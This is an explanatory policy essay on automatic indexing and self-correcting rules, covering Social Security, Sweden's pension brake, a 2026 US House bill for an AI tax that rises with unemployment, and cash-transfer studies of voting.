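Let N(t) be a policy number, such as a benefit or a tax rate, in year t.

| Kind | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | N(t) = N(0) | US federal minimum wage |
| Indexed | N(t) = N(0) × P(t)/P(0) | Ohio's minimum wage |
| Self-correcting | N(t) = N(0) + k × (X* − X(t)) | Swedish pensions |

P is an outside quantity, such as the price level. X is the condition the policy is meant to correct, and X* is the target for X. The gain, k, is positive if raising N raises X and negative if raising N lowers X.

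A fixed number, such as the EU's training-compute cutoff for AI models, stays the same until officials revise it. An indexed number, such as a Social Security benefit, moves with the national price level. Larger benefits usually have little effect on prices in return, but if they did push prices up, indexation would raise benefits again and create a reinforcing loop.

Only the self-correcting rule adds a balancing loop, because N and X each affect the other. Suppose a shock would lower X by 10 points, and each point added to N raises X by one. With a fixed or indexed number, X falls by the full 10. With a self-correcting number and a gain of k = 1, N rises by 5 and X falls by 5. With k = 4, X falls by 2. Meadows ranked the strength of balancing loops above parameters, so making a number self-correcting may have more effect than doubling it. But the target and the gain are still parameters,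 and a bad choice of either can make the rule useless or harmful.

Indexing a minimum wage to prices preserves its buying power, but does not make it respond to poverty or unemployment. Ohio's minimum wage rises with prices under a rule that voters put in the state constitution in 2006. It rose from $7.30 an hour in 2009 to $11.00 in 2026. The federal minimum is not indexed and has been $7.25 since July 2009. It would be about $10.90 in 2026 if it had risen in the same proportion as Ohio's, so it has lost about a third of its buying power.

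### How Social Security counted inflation twice

Social Security, the main US public pension, is financed mostly by a tax on wages. Until the 1970s Congress voted on every increase in benefits. *Congressional Intent Concerning the 'Notch' Issue*, a history by former congressional staff members Kelley and Humphreys, lists the increases alongside the rise in prices. Benefits did not rise between January 1940 and September 1950, while prices rose by 75.5 percent. A monthly cheque therefore lost about 43 percent of its buying power before Congress made up the loss with a single 77 percent increase.

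Later Congresses tended to be generous. Three increases between 1970 and 1972 raised benefits 52 percent, while prices had risen 23 percent since the previous increase in 1968. Official forecasts were based on no wage growth, so each year that wages grew produced a surplus that Congress could spend. In 1972 Congress dropped this assumption, which made room for a 20 percent increase, and adopted automatic adjustment in the same law. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Faces Dilemma on Retiree Cost-of-Living Hike* (1985), members of both parties wanted to protect retirees from inflation and remove the temptation to vote for large increases in election years. Wilbur Mills, then chairman of the House tax committee, recalled warning colleagues that they were giving up "a good political plum".

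The first automatic increase, of 8 percent, came in June 1975. The rule worked well for people who had already retired. According to Kelley and Humphreys' figures, their benefits rose by 185 percent between June 1974 and December 1993 while prices rose by 191 percent, so those benefits lost only about 2 percent of their buying power.

The error affected people who had not yet retired. Social Security calculated a new retiree's benefit by applying a set of percentages to average past earnings. Suppose those earnings average $500 a month and the benefit is half of that, or $250. If prices and wages both rise by 10 percent, average earnings eventually reach $550 and the benefit reaches $275, which keeps up with prices. But the 1972 law also raised the percentages in line with prices. In this example, half becomes 55 percent and the benefit rises to $302.50, an increase of 21 percent, or about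 twice the rise in prices.

The actual formula hid the problem at first. It paid a lower percentage on higher slices of earnings, and rising wages moved more of people's earnings into those slices. Suppose that a 1 percent rise in earnings therefore raised the benefit by only 0.45 percent. If prices rise by p percent a year and wages by w, the *replacement rate*, which is the benefit as a share of earnings, changes each year by about

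p − 0.55w

percent. The figure of 0.45 is illustrative. It makes the replacement rate stable at the 2.75 percent inflation and 5 percent wage growth that Congress expected in 1972.

| Inflation, p | Wage growth, w | Change in replacement rate per year | Replacement rate after 30 years, starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | −0.75% | 40% |
| 2.75% | 5% | 0 | 50% |
| 5% | 7% | +1.15% | 70% |
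| 8% | 8% | +3.6% | 144% |

In the last row, people would eventually receive more in retirement than they had earned at work. The expression has the same form as g − b in the calculation of AI's influence. Each increase applied to the previous year's percentages, so the increases compounded like interest, and the replacement rate grew without limit once p exceeded 0.55w. Nothing in the rule stopped this growth, because the replacement rate was not one of its inputs. One option that Senate staff listed in 1977 was to keep the old formula but cap the price adjustment at 55 percent of wage growth, the highest cap that would stop the growth in this example.

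Inflation reached 6.2 percent in 1973 and nearly twice that in 1974. That year Social Security's trustees reported that the payroll tax would have to rise by 27 percent of its existing rate to pay for promised benefits over the next 75 years. In January 1975 a panel of actuaries and economists under William Hsiao put the figure at 55 percent. It blamed about half the shortfall on lower birth rates and the rest on the benefit formula, which it said "responds irrationally to changes in the rate of inflation".

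Congress repaired the formula in December 1977. The new law made the percentages constant and adjusted each worker's past earnings for the growth of average wages since they were earned. Benefits would still rise with prices after retirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Security Benefits and Price Indexing* (2024) describes the same wage and price indexing in current law.

Even an obvious error in an automatic rule is hard to remove once people have planned their retirement around it. When Congress corrected the Social Security formula in 1977, it let people born before 1917 keep the old one, and those who kept working after 1978 often received noticeably larger pensions than slightly younger people with similar earnings. Complaints about this "notch" lasted into the 1990s. The federal Commission on the Social Security "Notch" Issue then found that the younger group had not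 been singled out, since the 1977 law was meant to reduce benefits for all future retirees.

### A basic income that keeps its buying power and loses its share

Congress also had to choose whether to index new benefits to wages or prices. A second panel under Hsiao proposed adjusting past earnings for prices, which would have cost less in the long run. Benefits for new retirees in 2020 would then have had about the same buying power as those for similar retirees in 1980, even though workers had become richer. Congress chose wage indexing, which keeps the replacement rate stable.

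The same choice would matter more for a basic income if AI made the economy grow very fast. Suppose everyone receives $1,000 a month, prices rise by 3 percent a year, and real output per person grows by 5 percent a year, more than twice its usual rate in the United States.

| Rule | Buying power after 10 years | Buying power after 20 years | Share of output per person after 20 years, compared with the start |
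|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at $1,000 | $744 | $554 | 21% |
| Indexed to prices | $1,000 | $1,000 | 38% |
| Indexed to output per person | $1,629 | $2,653 | 100% |

The fixed payment loses about a quarter of its buying power in ten years, since 1,000/1.03¹⁰ is 744. The price-indexed payment keeps its buying power, but at 5 percent annual growth, output per person rises by a factor of 1.05²⁰, or 2.65, in twenty years. A payment that began at 13 percent of output per person would end at 5 percent. At 2 percent growth, it would keep about two-thirds of its original share.

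That falling share would be a form of relative disempowerment. How well indexing protects even buying power depends on which prices the index includes. Suppose that each year rents rise by 6 percent, as AI companies compete for land, while all other prices fall by 2 percent. If rent makes up 35 percent of the index, the payment rises by only 0.8 percent a year. A person who spends 60 percent of the payment on rent needs it to rise by 2.8 percent a year to keep up. After ten years the payment covers only about 82 percent of what that person used to buy.

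Indexing to wages, as Congress did in 1977, could be even worse if AI held wages down while output grew. Indexing to output per person avoids this problem but does not add a balancing loop. A self-correcting basic income might instead rise whenever the public's share of total income fell below a target. That would correct the distribution of income but would probably not slow automation, because a basic income in Falk and Tsoukalas's model does not change a firm's choice between people and machines.

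### Sweden's pension brake

Sweden has a pension rule with a real balancing loop. Workers pay 16 percent of their earnings into the main public scheme, which records the money in individual accounts but uses most of it to pay current pensions. The accounts grow with average earnings, and pensions grow with average earnings minus 1.6 percent. Each year officials calculate the *balance ratio*:

balance ratio = (value of future contributions + reserve funds) / pensions owed

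If the ratio falls below 1, a "brake" slows the growth of accounts and pensions. It multiplies one plus the growth rate of average earnings by the ratio, so each hundredth below 1 takes about one percentage point off that year's growth. In an example from Barr and Diamond's *Improving Sweden's Automatic Pension Adjustment Mechanism* (2011), wages grow by 3.6 percent, and pensions rise by about 2 percent if the ratio is 1 but fall by 0.07 percent if it is 0.98. Slower growth reduces what the scheme owes, so the ratio recovers. Pensions then grow faster than usual until they have caught up.

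The 2008 stock market crash soon tested the brake for the first time. The reserve funds lost 21.3 percent, and the ratio for that year fell to 0.9672. Slow wage growth was already going to cut pensions by 1.3 percent in 2010, and Sundén (2009), in *The Swedish Pension System and the Economic Crisis*, calculated that the brake would increase the cut to 4.6 percent, with a general election due in September 2010.

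The five parties that had designed the system agreed to value the reserve funds at their three-year average, and parliament changed the law in October 2009. The expected cut in 2010 shrank to 3.0 percent, but the outlook for later years got worse.

| Year | Change in pensions, original rule | Change in pensions, revised rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | −4.6% | −3.0% |
| 2011 | −1.7% | −2.8% |
| 2012 | +0.8% | −0.5% |
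| Total | −5.5% | −6.2% |

These were forecasts made in 2009. The revision moved the pain past the election and, on these figures, slightly increased it.

The Swedish government also compensated pensioners with tax cuts. It cut their taxes by 3.5 billion kronor a year from 2010, according to its *Budget Statement* (2009). In March 2010 it signalled another cut of 5 billion from 2011, according to The Local's *Government promises tax cut for pensioners* (2010). The government's *Economic and Budget Policy Guidelines* said that most pensioner households would have more to spend as a result, even though the brake had reduced their pensions. The national pensions agency, Pensionsmyndigheten, acknowledged in its *Orange Report and Sweden's Pensions in 2008* (2010) that many pensioners still noticed that their pensions had fallen in cash terms for the first time in 2010.

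Weaver (2011), in *The Politics of Automatic Stabilization Mechanisms in Public Pension Programs*, sees the episode as evidence of resilience because the parties did not put new money into the pension scheme. The scheme itself was resilient, since its balancing mechanism kept working, but the tax cuts moved part of the cost to the general budget, which has no such mechanism.

Barr and Diamond object that the brake treats workers and retirees unequally. In one of their examples, a worker's account grows slowly for two years, then faster for two years to catch up. The worker ends with 1,672 kronor, compared with 1,668 under steady growth, because the faster rate also applies to new contributions. A retiree's pension returns to its old path, but the retiree never recovers the income lost in the meantime.

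Sweden now has the opposite problem, a pension surplus. In a February presentation, Pensionsmyndigheten (2026) gave a balance ratio of 1.1695 for 2026 and attributed the rise to later retirement, investment gains and more contributors. The Riksdag's *Surplus in the income pension system to be distributed* reports that parliament has voted for an "accelerator pedal" to raise pensions, which applies for the first time in 2027. It raises pensions only when the ratio is above 1.15, and the agency's provisional forecast for 2027 was 1.1472. The 1.15 figure is a cutoff, since the scheme's finances are not different in kind just above and just below it.

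### What an automatic rule needs

A self-correcting rule needs a measure that tracks the condition it is meant to correct. Sweden's ratio originally included the market value of the reserve funds on a single day, so even a temporary crash could cut pensions. A measure of people's influence would be much harder to construct. The 2026 House bill for an AI tax that rises with unemployment uses a figure that governments already collect, but people can keep their jobs and still lose influence over companies and governments.

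The rule's gain, or how strongly it responds, also has to suit its delay. Pensionsmyndigheten's *Mathematical description of the balance ratio* shows that Sweden applies each balance ratio two years after the year it describes. A simplified scheme can show the effect of this delay. It starts with a 4 percent shortfall and suffers no other shocks. Every January, it raises or lowers what it owes by the gain, k, times the gap between 1 and the ratio from two years before.

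| Gain, k | Ratio in year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0.964 | 0.968 | 0.971 | 0.974 | 0.977 |
| 1/3 | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0.973 | 0.986 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 1.001 |
| 1 | 0.960 | 0.960 | 1.000 | 1.042 | 1.042 | 1.000 | 0.960 |
| 1.5 | 0.960 | 0.960 | 1.021 | 1.086 | 1.053 | 0.932 | 0.864 |

With k = 1 and no delay, a single adjustment would close the gap. With the delay, the scheme makes a second cut before the first has shown up in the figures, overshoots, and returns to its original shortfall in year 6, after which the cycle repeats. The swings die out if the gain is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. But a gain of 0.1 leaves more than half of the shortfall after six years. Barr and Diamond recommend a gain below 1 to soften the shock to retirees, following the economists Alan Auerbach and Ronald Lee, who warned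 that too small a gain would not keep a pension system solvent. Pensionsmyndigheten now also defines a "damped" ratio that moves only a third as far from 1.

Delay would be a more serious problem for a tax on AI. If the cost of having AI do a task halved every year, a tax set using two-year-old figures would be based on four times the current cost.

Politicians can suspend or repeal even a well-designed rule. Weaver found that they are most likely to interfere when the cuts are large and an election is near. Germany passed a rule in 1997 that would have lowered pensions as people lived longer, and a new government abolished it after winning the 1998 election. In 2008, with an election due the next year, a later government suspended a different automatic reduction for two years, and pensions rose by 1.1 percent instead of 0.46 percent.

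Politicians can also interfere with the measure. In Canada, forecasts by the chief actuary can trigger higher contributions and a freeze on pension increases. Shortly before the first forecast under this rule was due, the government fired the chief actuary, Bernard Dussault. He said finance officials had pressed for more favourable assumptions. The government denied firing him over the forecast.

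Canada's rule does have one useful protection, since the correction happens by default unless ministers agree on another plan or the Cabinet blocks it. In Sweden the main protection was the agreement among the five parties, none of which could easily campaign against a rule it had helped to write. Weaver doubts that requiring a larger majority in parliament would add much protection, because once one big party proposes to soften a cut, the others have strong reasons to join it.

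Rules that raise benefits are much easier to keep. Social Security's automatic increases survived the crisis of the 1970s, and Congress's main change to their timing was to delay the 1983 increase by six months. An indexed basic income might have similar support from its recipients. A tax that rose automatically as AI spread would be harder to keep, because each increase would give a few large companies a strong reason to lobby to suspend it, while the benefit would be spread over the whole population.

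## The 2026 House bill for an AI tax that rises with unemployment

In August 2026 three US House Democrats proposed an automation tax on AI companies to pay for public jobs. Its rate would rise automatically with unemployment, a self-adjusting design like that of Swedish pensions. The starting rates of 2 and 3 percent are too low to return much work to people, so the bill's value as a protection depends on how strongly the rate responds, what it responds to and what the money pays for.

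### What the bill would do

Greg Casar of Texas, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Sara Jacobs of California introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 6 August. According to a summary by PRIA, also titled *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, it covers companies that develop large AI models, sell access to them or modify them, with exceptions for some research and nonprofit uses. Each company would owe the larger of two amounts:

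- a percentage of the market value of the tokens its models process
- a percentage of its revenue from AI services, including certain dealings with affiliated companies

According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the tax rates start at 2 percent for tokens and 3 percent for revenue while unemployment is 5 percent or less. Both rates increase as unemployment rises above 5 percent.

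A company that sells $100 million of tokens at market prices would owe $2 million under the token test and $3 million under the revenue test, so it would pay $3 million. The token test determines the tax only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue, which could happen if a company gives its AI away or bundles it with other products. In most cases, the "token tax" would therefore start out as a 3 percent tax on revenue. In an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, Casar said the double test would stop companies from escaping the tax by redefining a token.

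A tax on revenue also reaches companies that make no profit. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they lose money. A company with $10 billion in revenue and $12 billion in costs would owe $300 million under the bill and nothing in income tax.

All the money would go to a new Labor Department agency, the Work Protection Administration, named after the New Deal agency that created jobs in the 1930s. It would give grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits to hire people for work such as child care, elder care and housebuilding. The jobs would have to be full-time, with health insurance and at least 12 weeks of paid leave, and a person would have to do the main duties. Up to a fifth of the fund could pay for training.

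The House sent the bill to two committees. A fourth Democrat, Ro Khanna, signed on later in August. PRIA lists no votes on it. If it has not passed by the end of this Congress in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Other American proposals

The main alternatives differ mostly in what they would tax. The table draws on Osmonbekov, Leddy (in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*), the Tax Foundation, and *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (Office of Sen. Mark Kelly, 2026).

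| Who proposed it | What it would tax | Use of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Sen. Mark Kelly | Companies that benefit most from AI | A trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities |
| Sen. Ron Wyden | Gross receipts of data centre operators, at a rate still to be set | Mainly help for people AI harms economically |
| Sen. Elizabeth Warren | AI companies, partly according to their data centres' energy use | Investment in workers |
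| Sen. Bernie Sanders | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, through a one-time 50% tax | Shares in the companies for the public |
| Rep. Andrea Salinas | Data centres' electricity, at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Housing, public lands and infrastructure, among others |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Revenue from the use of AI models, at 3% | Redistribution |
| Gabriel Weinberg, founder of DuckDuckGo | Use of tokens, at 10% | – |

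Amodei suggested a 3 percent tax as a reasonable solution, though he said it was against his own economic interest. Weinberg said his company was willing to pay 10 percent.

Unlike the taxes, Sanders's plan would change who owns the companies. The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* justifies this by calling AI a public resource that draws its value from humanity's books, art, code and conversations. If the shares came with votes, the public would have a say in these companies even after they stopped needing human workers. In Meadows' ranking, that is a change of rules, which would have more leverage than any tax rate in the table.

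Wyden has also proposed tying unemployment benefits to the unemployment rate. Blake (2026) reports in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 percent, compared with the current standard of up to 26 weeks. Losing a job is no different in kind just above that cutoff than just below it. The House bill's tax starts to rise at a much lower unemployment rate.

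### What the unemployment rate would miss

The official US unemployment rate counts people who have no job and have looked for one in the past four weeks. According to PRIA, the bill uses a broader measure called U-4, which adds discouraged workers. These people want a job and have looked for one in the past year, but have stopped because they think no job is available to them.

The difference matters if AI leads people to stop looking for work because they think it is pointless. Suppose that out of 1,000 people, 950 have jobs, 45 are looking for one and 5 are discouraged. AI then replaces 50 of the 950 workers. The table shows how both measures depend on what those 50 do next.

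| What the 50 people do | Official rate | U-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the layoffs | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| They look for work | 9.5% | 10.0% |
| They look briefly, then give up | 4.8% | 10.0% |
| They have not looked for over a year | 4.8% | 5.3% |
| They find worse-paid jobs at once | 4.5% | 5.0% |

U-4 is a better choice than the official rate, which hardly moves when the 50 give up looking for work. But after a year without looking, they drop out of U-4 too. The tax rate would then fall almost to where it started, even though none of them had found work. If they took worse jobs straight away, the tax rate would never rise.

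U-4 also doesn't measure loss of influence among people who keep their jobs. A loan officer who used to decide on applications and now relays an AI system's decisions still counts as employed, as does a civil servant whom a minister no longer needs to consult. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, people have political weight because others depend on them, and that dependence could largely disappear before U-4 rose.

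The tax would also rise when something other than AI caused the unemployment. In April 2020 the pandemic pushed official unemployment above 14 percent, and under this bill the AI tax would have risen too. PRIA reports that the Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in extraordinary national emergencies. That power would cover another pandemic, but mass unemployment caused by AI might also look like an emergency, and AI companies would have a strong reason to ask for a suspension when the tax rate was highest.

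Choi and Connell, whose abstract appears on TaxProf Blog (2026), propose a rule that could avoid some of these problems. An independent body would set a national sales tax on AI use based on the unemployment AI causes or the change in real wages. If wages rose, the tax could become a subsidy. In their comparison, only this rule improved welfare in both worlds they considered. It would account for the people in the table who moved to worse-paid jobs. However, average wages can also mislead. They jumped in spring 2020 because so many low-paid workers had lost their jobs and dropped out of the average. Companies could also dispute any judgement about which layoffs AI caused.

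The House bill would at least improve the evidence by authorising $20 million a year from 2027 to 2031 for the Bureau of Labor Statistics to study AI's effects, including lower pay, shorter hours and more temporary work. The tax rate would not depend on the results, but a later Congress could use them to choose a better measure for setting it.

### How strongly the tax would respond

Even with a perfect measure, the tax would have to raise enough money to create many jobs. Suppose the layoffs would raise unemployment from 5 to 10 percent without the programme. Assume that taxable AI sales are $1 trillion a year, about 3 percent of US output, and that the tax does not reduce them. Assume also that a public job costs $80,000 a year and that the labour force is 170 million. Each percentage point of tax would then raise $10 billion a year and pay for 125,000 jobs, which would lower unemployment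 by about 0.07 percentage points.

The table shows where unemployment would settle under several illustrative schedules for raising the tax as unemployment rises, each starting from the bill's 3 percent tax on revenue. None of these is the bill's own schedule.

| Rise in the tax for each point of unemployment above 5 | Final tax rate | Public jobs | Final unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 0.4 million | 9.8% |
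| 1 point | 7.5% | 0.9 million | 9.5% |
| 5 points | 20% | 2.6 million | 8.5% |
| 10 points | 31% | 3.8 million | 7.8% |

Higher unemployment raises the tax, and the tax reduces unemployment, but this balancing loop is weak. A schedule that adds one point of tax for each point of unemployment would remove about a tenth of the increase in unemployment. To remove half of it, the tax would have to reach 34 percent.

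The response would also be late. Layoffs would first have to show up in the statistics and raise an annual tax. Officials would then award the revenue through a grant competition, and cities and nonprofits would start hiring only after that. This could easily take more than a year, and the tax itself would start only a year after the bill became law. In the scheme based on Sweden's pensions, a strong response combined with a delay caused growing swings. The response here is too weak to cause such swings, but the help may be too small and arrive too late.

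The tax could in principle also reduce layoffs by making AI more expensive. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), the sponsors' press release, says the tax would help cancel out the tax break companies get for automating a job. A levy of about 19.5 percent on AI would close the gap between the effective tax rates given earlier, 25.5 percent on labour and 5 percent on software and equipment. The starting rate of 3 percent is less than a sixth of that. Even equal taxes would affect only tasks for which AI and labour already cost close to the same.

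### Counting tokens

According to Leddy, the bill defines tokens as discrete units of data. That definition covers almost anything, and companies decide how their models divide text into tokens. Suppose a company sells a billion tokens at $5 per million, for $5,000. It then makes its tokens twice as long, so the same text contains half a billion, and doubles the price to $10 per million. A 2 percent tax on the tokens' value raises $100 either way, while a fixed charge of 10 cents per million tokens would raise $100 before the change and $50 after.

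A drawback of taxing value is that the tax collects less per token when prices fall. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter that collects objections to token taxes, says token prices fell roughly 200-fold a year for two years in a row. That figure probably describes the price of a given level of ability rather than the average price customers pay, since many keep moving to newer models. The table shows how one such fall would affect the two kinds of tax.

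| Price per million tokens | Fixed charge of $0.10, as a share of the price | 3 percent tax, in cents |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1% | 30 |
| $1 | 10% | 3 |
| $0.05 | 200% | 0.15 |

As AI gets cheaper, a fixed charge per token grows relative to the price of AI, and the newsletter warns that it could become confiscatory. A percentage tax shrinks relative to a worker's pay. A fixed charge does weaken if better models need fewer tokens for the same task, or if inflation raises pay. It is also easy to set at the wrong level, since even a hundredth of a cent per token would add $100 to the price of a million tokens.

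Companies give away many tokens or use them internally. These tokens have no price, so officials would have to estimate what they would have sold for. The sponsors' press release refers to tokens that companies sell, while PRIA's summary refers to tokens they process, a much broader category. As AI companies use more of their own AI, a tax limited to sales would miss a growing part of AI use.

Auditors could check some token counts from outside by buying access like any other customer, sending text of known length and comparing the bill with their own count. This would not work for in-house use and would be less reliable for reasoning that some models generate but customers cannot see. In both cases, auditors could estimate usage from a data centre's chips and electricity, or inspect its records, which would take more expertise and access.

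### Models that companies run themselves or buy abroad

Anyone can download an *open-weight* model and run it without paying its developer. For these models, the bill would tax the company that deploys the model, but only if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs, which is hard to establish. A bank might use an open model to answer customers and lay nobody off, but stop replacing employees who leave. A new bank that had never employed anyone to answer customers would have no workforce costs to reduce, so it might owe nothing, even if its competition led older banks to cut jobs.

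American customers could also avoid the tax by switching to foreign AI services. The AI Daily Brief argues that they would, and that a tax collected from providers therefore amounts to a subsidy for running AI abroad. At 3 percent, a company that spends $10 million a year on AI would save $300,000 by switching, which may not be worth the trouble. At 20 percent, it would save $2 million. The incentive to switch would be greatest when unemployment was high and the programme most needed the money. Congress could limit switching by collecting the tax from the American buyer, wherever the seller is. European countries already do this with value-added tax when a business buys services from abroad.

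The bill could also tax the same AI service more than once as it is resold. Suppose a developer sells access to its model to a software company for $100. The software company adapts the model and sells the result to a consultancy for $150, and the consultancy uses it to sell an AI service for $250. If each sale is taxed at 3 percent, the total tax is $15, or 6 percent of the final price. One company that did everything itself would pay $7.50. Unless the Treasury's rules gave credit for tax already paid, the bill would favour the largest companies, whose growing influence is part of the disempowerment problem.

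### Raising money or slowing automation

In an article republished by his office, Rep. Greg Casar says the tax is meant both to slow job losses and to fund a jobs programme. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, object that these aims conflict. A tax that sharply reduces the use of AI leaves little to tax, so one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down.

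The conflict shows up even in a single job. Let w be a worker's hourly pay, c the cost of AI that does the same work, and t the tax rate. A company replaces the worker only if the AI is still cheaper after tax, so

c + tc < w

The tax collected on that work, tc, must therefore be less than w − c, so it can never cover the pay of the worker the AI replaced. The table applies this to a worker paid $28 an hour and assumes that a public job costs the same.

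| | AI costs $8.40 an hour | AI costs $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Tax collected per hour at 3% | $0.25 | $0.06 |
| Hours of replaced work needed to fund one hour of public work | 111 | 467 |
| Tax rate at which the worker costs no more than the AI | 233% | 1,300% |
| Most the tax can collect per hour | just under $19.60 | just under $26 |

Casar argues that AI use grows as unemployment grows, so the tax will raise money when people need it. But what companies spend on AI can be a small fraction of the wages they save, and the cheaper the AI, the less a percentage tax collects for each lost job. The programme could employ most displaced workers only if it also collected a lot of tax on AI that replaces nobody, or if the tax rate were hundreds of percent.

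Other taxes face a similar conflict. Gordon and Patel note that a tax on the computing power used for training discourages training and raises less money as training becomes more efficient. A tax on windfall profits would not discourage AI use, but such profits are hard to capture and may be years away.

### The case against the tax

The Tax Foundation, which opposes a special tax on AI, finds no evidence of massive disruption yet and thinks the case that AI is the main reason for the slow market in entry-level office jobs is weak. It cites 4.4 percent unemployment and 83.7 percent labour force participation among people of prime working age. Serena Booth, a computer scientist quoted in the sponsors' press release, says that if the predictions of mass job losses are wrong, the tax will raise little. This is only partly true, because the 3 percent applies whatever happens to employment. The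 rate would stay low, but the tax on a very useful AI that put nobody out of work could still come to billions.

Opponents also dispute that automation caused the fall in labour's share of income. Economists have offered other explanations, including trade and the market power of large companies. If those explanations are right, taxing AI would not reverse the past decline. But they are less relevant to AI that can do most office work, and the bill's rate depends on future unemployment, whatever caused the past decline.

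The economists' most persuasive objection is that the bill taxes something businesses use to make other things, which raises costs throughout production. The Cato Institute (2026) warns that taxes on AI's inputs compound in this way and reward companies for avoiding whatever is taxed, even if the alternative is less efficient. Many economists would rather tax consumption. In *The Future of Tax Policy* (2026), Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood see consumption taxes as the main replacement for taxes on labour if AI displaces workers. They also foresee a later stage in which AI systems absorb a growing share of resources. A tax on what people consume would then miss much of the economy, and governments might have to tax AI systems directly.

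Gordon and Patel would tax income from capital more heavily. Thomson Reuters reports that the Bipartisan Policy Center also considers such broad reforms simpler and more durable than a special AI tax, and thinks they could raise more money. They are probably the better way to fund public services. But a tax on consumption or pure profit doesn't change a company's choice between a person and a machine. Only reforms that narrow the gap between taxes on wages and taxes on equipment would keep people doing some marginal tasks.

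The supporters' fears about public revenue may also be overstated. Ramzanali cites Korinek and Lockwood's figure that about three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, and warns that the tax base could shrink even while the economy grows. But Gordon and Patel describe scenarios by the economists Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner, in all of which AI improves the federal budget. Official forecasts put federal debt at 175 percent of GDP in 2056, and in these scenarios AI lowers that by 39 to 49 percentage points. The largest reduction comes when workers lose their jobs to AI and the gains go to owners of capital. Although this is reassuring about the budget, it is worrying for people's influence, because a government whose finances improved as people lost their jobs would have less reason to prevent those losses.

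### Public jobs as a source of influence

Casar chose jobs over cash because he considers a small basic income "dystopic" and thinks Americans want to contribute. This choice could matter more for people's influence than the tax rate. Families depend on child care and elder care, so workers who provide them can gain influence by threatening to strike, while someone who receives a payment has nothing comparable to withhold. But this influence comes from being needed, so it would be much weaker in jobs that exist mainly to keep people employed, or that AI could take over as soon as the rules allowed it.

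The funding would also be unstable. The bill gives priority to permanent jobs, but if the programme succeeded in moving unemployed people into them, U-4 would fall, and so would the tax rate that funds their wages. The Work Protection Administration would then have to cut jobs, draw on reserves saved when unemployment was high, or rely on AI sales growing fast enough to make up the difference. Cities that relied on its grants to run services such as nurseries would also be exposed to any shortfall.

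## Cash-transfer experiments and political participation

People who live on a government payment have no work to withhold, but they can still vote, protest and write to politicians. If a secure income helped them do more of this, cash might make up for some of the influence they lost along with their jobs. Researchers can test this idea with *unconditional cash transfers*, which have no work or spending requirements. Corinth and Mayhew (2026) counted at least 122 American pilots between 2017 and 2025, worth $481 million, with more than 40,000 recipients. Four studies of voting in the United States, Finland and Brazil reached different results, partly because they tested different things.

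### Why income might make people vote

In the 1990s the political scientists Henry Brady, Sidney Verba and Kay Lehman Schlozman argued that people need time, money and skills to take part in politics, a view known as the *resource theory of participation*. Even to vote, most Americans have to register before a deadline, learn something about the candidates, find the polling place and get there on a weekday. A person with a car, savings and flexible hours can manage this more easily than one who works shifts and is behind on the rent. Extra money should therefore raise participation most among poor people, since richer people face few obstacles that money could remove.

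Richer people vote more. *Policy feedback and voter turnout* (Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen, 2024) found that 63 percent of employed Finns in the areas it studied voted in the 2017 municipal elections, compared with 36 percent of unemployed Finns. *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior* (Akee, Copeland and colleagues, 2018) points out that this is odd in one respect, because high earners give up more income for each hour they spend voting. But people with higher incomes also tend to have more education, and they may have grown up with parents who voted. If such differences explain the correlation, giving people money will not raise turnout. To test this, researchers need an experiment, or an event that gives some people money for reasons unrelated to politics.

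### More money for adults

OpenResearch, an American research organisation, ran one of the largest trials. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, provided some of the funding. OpenResearch's non-profit partners gave 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month, choosing at random who got which. The analysis plan, *The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers*, limited the trial to people aged 21 to 40 with household incomes up to three times the official poverty line. It excluded anyone on disability benefits or housing subsidies, who might have lost that support by accepting the money.

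*The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* (Broockman, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found no effect of cash transfers on voting or other political participation. The researchers checked official records of who voted in the 2022 primaries and general election, and asked participants whether they had done any of eight things in the past year, such as signing a petition, attending a demonstration, contacting a politician or giving money to a political cause. They could rule out an effect as large as the difference in turnout normally seen between people whose incomes differ by a similar amount. Money alone therefore cannot explain the correlation between income and turnout, at least for this group over three years.

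The trial could have missed a smaller effect. If about 40 percent of people vote, its simplest comparison has a standard error of 1.9 percentage points, so the 95 percent confidence interval (roughly the range of effects compatible with the data) extends nearly 4 points either side of the estimate. Adjusting for whether people had voted before would narrow the interval, but probably not enough to distinguish a 2-point effect from none. Recipients' income also rose by less than the payment. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, found that recipients' other income fell by about $1,800 a year, which left them about $9,600 a year better off than the control group.

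In interviews, almost all recipients said the money had not changed their political activity. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports that people in both groups gave much the same reasons for avoiding politics, including hostility, disillusionment and not knowing enough. Some said they lacked the time or energy to follow politics, as the resource theory would predict, but recipients gave this reason too. One recipient who became active credited a friend she had met while volunteering at a health clinic.

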